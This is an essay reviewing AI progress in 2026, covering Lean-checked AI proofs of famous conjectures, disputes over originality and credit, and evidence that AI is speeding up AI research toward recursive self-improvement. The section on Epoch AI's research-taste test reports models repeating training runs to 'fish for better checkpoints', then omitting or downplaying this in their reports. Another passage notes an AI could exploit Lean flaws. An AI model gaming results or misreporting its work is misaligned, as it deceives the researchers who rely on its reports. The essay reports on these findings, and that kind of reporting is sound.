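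Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof also seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". The official problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, whereas most mathematicians want to know what a fluid does by itself. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blow-up without an outside force, again with heavy use of AI.

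On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred results at once. Aaronson counts 372 and Quanta Magazine 377, and most of them came from a single prompt, according to Quanta reporting that Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises. Three of the most important were these:

- The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP.
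- L = BPL means that a computer with very little memory gains no power from making random choices. Experts had never seriously doubted it, but a whole community was trying to prove it.
- The quasi-Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

The full Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes up to *n* differs from a standard estimate by at most about *n*^(1/2). The October result gives a limit of about *n*^(7/8), and nobody had previously proved any exponent below 1. For *n* = 10^24, ignoring smaller factors, the two limits are about 10^12 and 10^21, so the weaker one is a billion times larger. Even so, one number theorist told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker limit.

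On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. Such a proof is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, showing that the theory's lightest particle has mass, was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it relies on.

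Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had guided Claude for months, whereas OpenAI had used single prompts. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

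Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a table. The determinant and the permanent add up the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. A polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant of an *n* × *n* table, but not the permanent. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the minimum number of operations that each company proved the permanent needs. Anthropic's minimum grows like exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's like exp(*c*(log *n*)^(5/4)), for some constant *c*. Both eventually exceed every polynomial, since *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*). Two companies' systems reached the result on the same day, so the ability doesn't belong to one unusual model.

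### What a Lean check guarantees

Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, Torres reports. No one could have refereed such a proof by hand, but within a day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared full confidence in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

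- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before the proof existed.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independently written programs checked the logic. For two of these programs there is also a mathematical guarantee, which assumes standard set theory, that they will never pass an invalid argument.

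Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. His checks also cover the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit flaws in Lean to prove something false, though he saw no sign of this. No AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction by then, although several without one had.

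A more common problem is that the Lean code may prove something other than what people think it does. Gasarch worries about mistakes in translating a theorem into code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof OpenAI released for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. If they are right, the theorem can still be true, but the check does not support the written argument. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no written argument to match.

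Human proofs of this length are not clearly more reliable. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft.

The checks are good evidence that AI can solve the hardest problems people pose, but they don't show whether the ideas are new, because a proof checker verifies routine and brilliant steps in the same way.

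### Whether the ideas were new

Mathematicians' early judgements vary from one result to the next.

| Result | Where the main ideas came from | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | A distant branch of mathematics | Quanta Magazine |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | A surprising combination of well-known ideas | Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses |
| Unique Games Conjecture | A completely new recursive construction | Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years |
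| Faster matrix multiplication | An approach unlike the one behind earlier records | Aaronson |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory | Partly from human work that OpenAI credited poorly | The expert committee |
| Riemann hypothesis | Most of the number theory of the last 50 years | Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist |

Wolf wrote in 2025 that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. The unit distance and quasi-Riemann results produced new knowledge this way. Number theorists had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, but the proof used only existing ones. If combining old ideas doesn't count as creative, most human mathematics doesn't either. Gasarch makes this point as a joke, writing that AI, unlike most mathematicians, merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly.

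The Unique Games proof is better evidence of a new method. Proofs of this kind store a possible answer in an error-correcting code, so that a few random checks can reveal whether it is right. Specialists had few suitable codes. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Moshkovitz telling her husband that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and calling it "some alien craziness". She wrote this on the night of the release, about a paper she found impossible to read without AI's help, and she thought there might still be a proof using a more natural code. But few people are better placed to recognise a construction that is new to the field.

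Navier–Stokes is a weaker case. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the method that Alpöge and Buckmaster used. Terence Tao (2026) explains that it builds a solution in stages by adding small, rapidly varying waves to a slower flow, which amplifies them exponentially until they dominate and the next stage begins. Buckmaster learned that OpenAI's team was using a similar approach. The November proof, for the equations without an outside force, takes another route, but *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes that route too as one of the expected ones.

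OpenAI's poor references also make originality hard to judge. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps are new and which are well known. She accuses OpenAI of omitting proper attribution and publishing serious errors. Some constructions that look new may turn out to be borrowed once specialists have worked through the papers. Understanding the Riemann proof will probably take years. By 22 November Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, had a 265-page working guide for the original hypothesis, but it still depended on 13 statements he had not proved outright.

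On present evidence, AI has found new methods, though much less often than it has solved problems. It has also contradicted experts, contrary to Wolf's picture of it as a yes-man. It disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, which most mathematicians had believed. In October, OpenAI's release settled a question about quantum computers that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. But people had already asked both questions, so the model did not have to suspect on its own that the field was wrong.

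### Science without a proof checker

An AI system can try thousands of mathematical arguments and discard the ones that the proof checker Lean rejects. A biologist with a new hypothesis has to run an experiment, which may take months and still leave some doubt. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee similar success in biology, chemistry or most of physics.

The best-known biological result came from Anthropic in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, as many hours as a full-time employee works in ten years, although an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. At the start of October, no one knew what the system did.

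Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that a team there had already made "essentially the same finding" and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. In the New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

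If Anthropic is right, the overlap is evidence that the AI can make original discoveries. Wolf's essay ends by proposing a similar test: take a recent discovery that a model cannot know about, and see whether the model starts asking the right questions. Agents that independently repeated specialists' unpublished work would have passed part of that test. But the Copenhagen team had put its work into Claude, so outsiders can't be sure the agents' work was independent. The Navier–Stokes dispute has the same problem because Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex. As more researchers use these tools, it will become harder to find a discovery that no AI company's systems could have had access to.

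The enzyme search also resembles solving a problem already posed more than having a new idea. Biologists knew that databases might hold undiscovered relatives of CRISPR, and roughly what to look for. Wolf admired Doudna and Charpentier for seeing a new use for a system others had already described. Nobody yet knows even what the new enzymes do in nature.

The most important physics results of 2026 were theorems about existing theories. The Yang–Mills proof gives one such theory a rigorous mathematical foundation but predicts nothing new for an experiment to measure. Five days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that a solution would not radically change how meteorologists model the weather, because they already know from experience how well their simulations work. A result in the October release might bear on how hard it is to decode the radiation from a black hole, but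 only if someone finds an efficient way to construct a component that the paper merely proves to exist.

These results show that AI can contribute to science when the work is searching data or proving theorems. They are weak evidence that it can form a new hypothesis about nature and design an experiment to test it.

### Posing new questions

People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, but there are smaller signs that AI can find its own questions. By April, some systems could formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with little human help, according to Quanta Magazine. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a related result that nobody had asked for, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The result was close to the assigned problem, though, and extended mathematicians'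 existing ideas.

The results of 2026 are far from what Hassabis and Wolf asked for. None amounts to a new theory on the scale of relativity or a new field of mathematics. Part of the reason may be that a field counts as fruitful only after others have worked in it for years. The codes in the Unique Games proof could start a new field, but it is too early to tell.

Hassabis's test is also hard to run. Ordinary models are trained on texts about relativity, so a developer would have to train a new one only on texts from before Einstein's work, and there are far fewer of those. A failure might then show only that the model had too little training data.

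Solving problems faster could even make new questions rarer for a while. Tao thinks Navier–Stokes mattered to mathematicians mainly for the ideas they would develop while working on it, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians are now asking whether AI might "solve" their discipline as it is said to have solved chess. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses this question. But chess has fixed rules and one aim, while mathematicians keep choosing new things to study. Moshkovitz imagines a future that is "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, because AI could help check those ideas and carry them out.

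How much this gap delays AGI depends on the definition. By Hassabis's definition, a system that cannot originate theories is not AGI. LEAP's definition requires only better work than the 90th-percentile professional on most tasks in each occupation, and very few scientists ever overturn a theory. Wolf himself thinks such breakthroughs happen only once or twice a year in all of science. AI could therefore meet LEAP's definition, or automate much of AI research, without making such breakthroughs, provided it can choose sensible experiments.

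## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI research is the only science whose results change how fast AI improves. It seldom requires genius, because most of the work is writing code, running experiments and deciding which results to follow up. In November 2026 METR reported that AI had probably begun to speed up this work a great deal at Anthropic, and within a week the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier.

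### The loop and its brakes

Researchers at an AI company think of an improvement, write code to test it, run the experiment, study the result and build whatever works into the next model. When AI agents take over some steps, the company can try more ideas each month, so its next model improves more than it otherwise would. That model can take over more steps and do them more reliably, which speeds up the following round. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

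The computing power that experiments need is one limit on how much AI can speed up AI research. An agent may write the code for a test in minutes, but running the test may occupy thousands of chips for a week. A company with a thousand ideas and enough chips to test a hundred gains little from more ideas, and would gain more from research taste, the skill of choosing the best ones to test.

Progress could also slow because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose doubling the efficiency of a company's software takes six months, and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If every doubling also lets AI do twice as much research in the same time, the next one takes 6 × 1.5 / 2 = 4.5 months, the one after that 3.4 months, and so on. The waits would never add up to more than 24 months, although physical limits would end the process at some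 point. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity because it needs no extra chips. But if each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the waits grow to nine months and then 13.5, so progress slows down.

### What METR learned from programmers

For a long time the best evidence on the first step of the loop was discouraging. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR (2025) found that the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected to save about a quarter of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved a fifth.

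The result applied to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their code thoroughly, so it soon went out of date. The gap between how fast the programmers felt they worked and their measured times has stayed relevant for longer, because much of the later evidence consists of employees' estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) then ran a follow-up, which gave the speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times that the AI Futures Project weighed against Anthropic's survey. The experiment had become hard to run, partly because AI was so useful that some programmers refused to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who had several agents running at once. METR thought programmers were probably gaining more by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

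Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its staff were producing about eight times as much code as before. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the resulting gain in research. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that code and other work can partly substitute for each other, and that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Under these assumptions, a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

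If thinking and reading were a strict bottleneck, with every piece of research needing a fixed amount of each, coding that took no time would at most double a researcher's output, and the amount of code would also only double. The eightfold increase in code therefore suggests either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the new code adds little. A commenter on Kwa's note described the second possibility from experience, saying that a team can test more product ideas than before but still finds good ones about as often. METR (2026) published the calculation, but others at the organisation disagree with it.

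Surveys of Anthropic's staff are even harder to interpret. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were crude and people are bad at such estimates. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what questions the company's later survey had contained and how long people had spent answering them. Even accurate answers wouldn't show how much the company as a whole had sped up. If nine employees work four times as fast but the tenth, whose approval everyone needs, works at the old speed, the company may hardly speed up.

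### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment avoids this problem by measuring how fast the models improve. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

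The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier pace was already fast, since scores on Epoch AI's own index had begun rising about twice as fast in spring 2024.

METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from every other developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, as possible explanations for the lower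 figure.

The result depends heavily on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) acknowledges that someone who looks only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in the trend. The newer internal models make that argument much harder to maintain. They raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

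METR guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the current speed-up. It thought other factors had contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

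Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret it.

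The redactions make the 80% the weakest of METR's main numbers, but I would not dismiss it as a company's boast.

Anthropic had made a more modest claim. Its public report in August put AI's speed-up of its research at less than double, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In a confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

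Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

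### Why 1.7 is a large number

The AI Futures Project turned METR's estimates into a single figure, a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributed 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Adding 80% of the increase to the original pace would give 1.8 instead. Applying the same 80% on a logarithmic scale to METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 gives a range from 1.2 to 2.4, which doesn't include any error in the 80% itself.

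A company whose staff became 1.7 times as productive would not progress 1.7 times as fast, because staff are only one of the things it needs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from overall progress to the help that researchers must be getting. Her method, applied to the project's 1.7, goes as follows:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better software. Suppose each used to contribute half, and only the software part has sped up. Software must then be improving 2.4 times as fast, since (1 + 2.4) / 2 = 1.7.
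2. Better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose they matter equally, so that progress follows the square root of their product. If experiment compute grows only as fast as before, labour has to rise by 2.4², or about 5.8 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. After some months at the higher pace, researchers need even more help just to maintain it.

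Cotra starts from a full doubling and estimates four to nine times as much labour before the third step, and perhaps ten times after it. She compares the tenfold increase to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This is a stronger claim than saying the staff would be ten times larger, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one.

Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees informally report. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, given how badly METR's programmers judged their own speed. The calculation also depends heavily on labour's assumed share of software progress. If labour counts for 70%, the 5.8 falls to 3.5, and if it counts for 30%, the 5.8 rises to about 18. Someone who thinks experiments matter far more than labour should therefore doubt that AI caused most of the speed-up, because AI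 would have had to provide an implausible amount of help.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

In the project's November update, published five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues judged the speed-up to be about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their own model, Daniel Kokotajlo's.

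They estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Assumes no further speed-up from automation |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI multiplies their labour | Mid-2028 | Employees may exaggerate; growth may be faster than exponential |
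| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 | Assumes no further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | Depends on whether AI was already helping a year ago |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Assumes a software-only singularity |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) | Relies on runs that the model had considered very unlikely |

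The February date moves later if the modellers also require AI's contribution to have been 1.2 in May, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in a typical run that only has to reach 1.7 by November.

All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters want such a slowdown, and argue that companies are not on track to make a SAR safe.

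That assumption may not hold. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had by then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after a security incident. But narrow restrictions may slow research less than they appear to. When OpenAI limited where staff could run its Astra models in August, the number of chips working on those models fell by 59% in a week, but other models made up about 85% of the drop.

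The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on METR's assessment, Anthropic's own data or both, so an error in either would move several dates together. The result had less than a 4% chance under the model, which could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. A true speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3 would fit inside METR's range and would have been much more likely under the model. The forecasters looked for mistakes in their model, reached no strong conclusions, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

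Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that others were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, although Anthropic had suggested at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR reported. Mowshowitz also cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. That extrapolation uses Anthropic's automation data too, so it adds little independent support.

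Ramez Naam argues that such extrapolations do not match what companies see in their own work. Besides the gap he found for METR's time horizons, he compared the original *AI 2027* scenario with OpenAI's and Google's internal results and found that the scenario's horizons were more than 110 times as long as the measured ones. This is hard to reconcile with a speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, unless AI can greatly accelerate research while completing only short tasks by itself.

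### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures suggest that AI can speed up AI research. OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes a research staff that runs agents all day. In mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less in total than the humans. Experiments per researcher were at a record high. So many people had stopped asking colleagues for technical help that one support team ended its office hours.

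OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown, which would increase the number of experiments anyway. It expects the tasks that AI does worst to become the new bottlenecks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

The company announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, able to carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

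In November OpenAI published a follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), which reported how often agents succeeded without help. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the results varied by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

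A success rate of 46% implies a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. But the horizon on OpenAI's work grew only a little more slowly than on METR's tasks. In the simplified formula for time horizons with *b* = 1, the rise from 23% to 46% means the horizon grew 2.9-fold in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. Naam found much slower growth between June and October, but he looked at the 80% horizon. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the progress.

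AI agents can therefore greatly speed up research even if they can only complete short tasks. A researcher who gives agents 20 two-hour tasks a day, and quickly notices which half failed, may get several times as much done without any agent finishing a week-long project alone. But the agents still need a supervisor who knows what to try next, so this kind of speed-up is weaker evidence that AI will soon replace that supervisor.

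### Research taste

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* distinguishes a superhuman coder, which only has to implement experiments, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which also has to choose them. Taste in choosing experiments is valuable because the compute to run them is scarce. If better judgement raises the share of experiments that succeed from one in 20 to one in five, the same chips produce four times as many useful results.

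Epoch AI ran the most direct public test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method. The test was based on a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model got a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of computation on a graphics chip, but no internet access. It then had to think of ideas, test them and decide when to stop.

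Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The model also seems to have adapted older methods it had already learned. Claude Fable 5's idea produced essentially no improvement.

Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, even though their working notes indicated that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. If a person has to check every claim, the checking takes up much of the time that AI saves.

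Two newer models were probably trained on descriptions of the human method, but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The test is harsh because it compares AI with a published success. Most human researchers who used 3,000 chip-hours to look for a new method would also fail to match a good recent paper, though Epoch AI has no figure for how many would succeed. The test also covers only one task. Even so, both models fell short of reporting their failures honestly, which should not require any originality.

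In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar finding in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

These findings conflict with part of the AI Futures Project's forecast. In the typical model run that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at the company in September 2026. The public evidence suggests its taste was worse than that. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and Epoch AI's agents chose poor directions and stuck to them. One reply is that companies have better models than the public does and run them with vastly more computing power, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford has pointed out. Another is that the speed-up so far may have come almost entirely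 from coding and experiments, with people supplying the taste. If so, the speed-up is real but the February date is too early, because AI is worst at the last part of the work.

### What this would mean for the date of AGI

The distance to AGI can be measured in years of progress at the old pace, counted from October 2025. Someone who at that time expected AGI in October 2035 thought it was ten such years away. The table shows when AGI would arrive if the pace changes but the distance does not.

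| Pace since October 2025 | Five years away | Ten years away | Twenty years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | October 2030 | October 2035 | October 2045 |
| Twice the old pace until the end of 2027, then back to it | Mid-2028 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2043 |
| Twice the old pace throughout | April 2028 | October 2030 | October 2035 |
| Doubles every year (2, 4, 8 and 16 times) | Mid-2027 | April 2028 | Early 2029 |

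If the speed-up stays at its current level, someone who expected AGI in 2035 should now expect it in about 2030. If it compounds, even someone who expected AGI in the 2040s should now expect it before 2030. This is why one company's disputed estimate moved forecasts so much.

Assuming that the speed-up holds steady is less cautious than it appears, because ideas get harder to find and AI has to help more every year just to keep the pace at double. If computing power for experiments limits the gains, the second row is the closest, and the speed-up brings AGI forward by only about two years. That limit would tighten around 2030, when the chip supply is likely to grow more slowly. A SAR could loosen it by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones, but nobody knows by how much.

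The table also treats all progress as one quantity, whereas METR measured well-specified tasks. Someone who expects AGI late because AI cannot learn on the job, or handles messy work badly, has less reason to change their forecast. Until automated researchers work on those problems directly, progress on them may not be twice as fast as before, and there may be none. A SAR would still not meet LEAP's definition of AGI, which covers far more than AI research.

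Another measurement in spring 2027 could show whether AI's contribution to the pace of research is growing steadily, accelerating or levelling off. In one version of the AI Futures Project's forecast, that contribution rose from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November. By May 2027 it would reach 2.2 if it rose by the same amount again, or about 3.5 if the part above 1 grew by the same factor again. A figure still near 1.7 would mean that limits on the growth are already taking effect.
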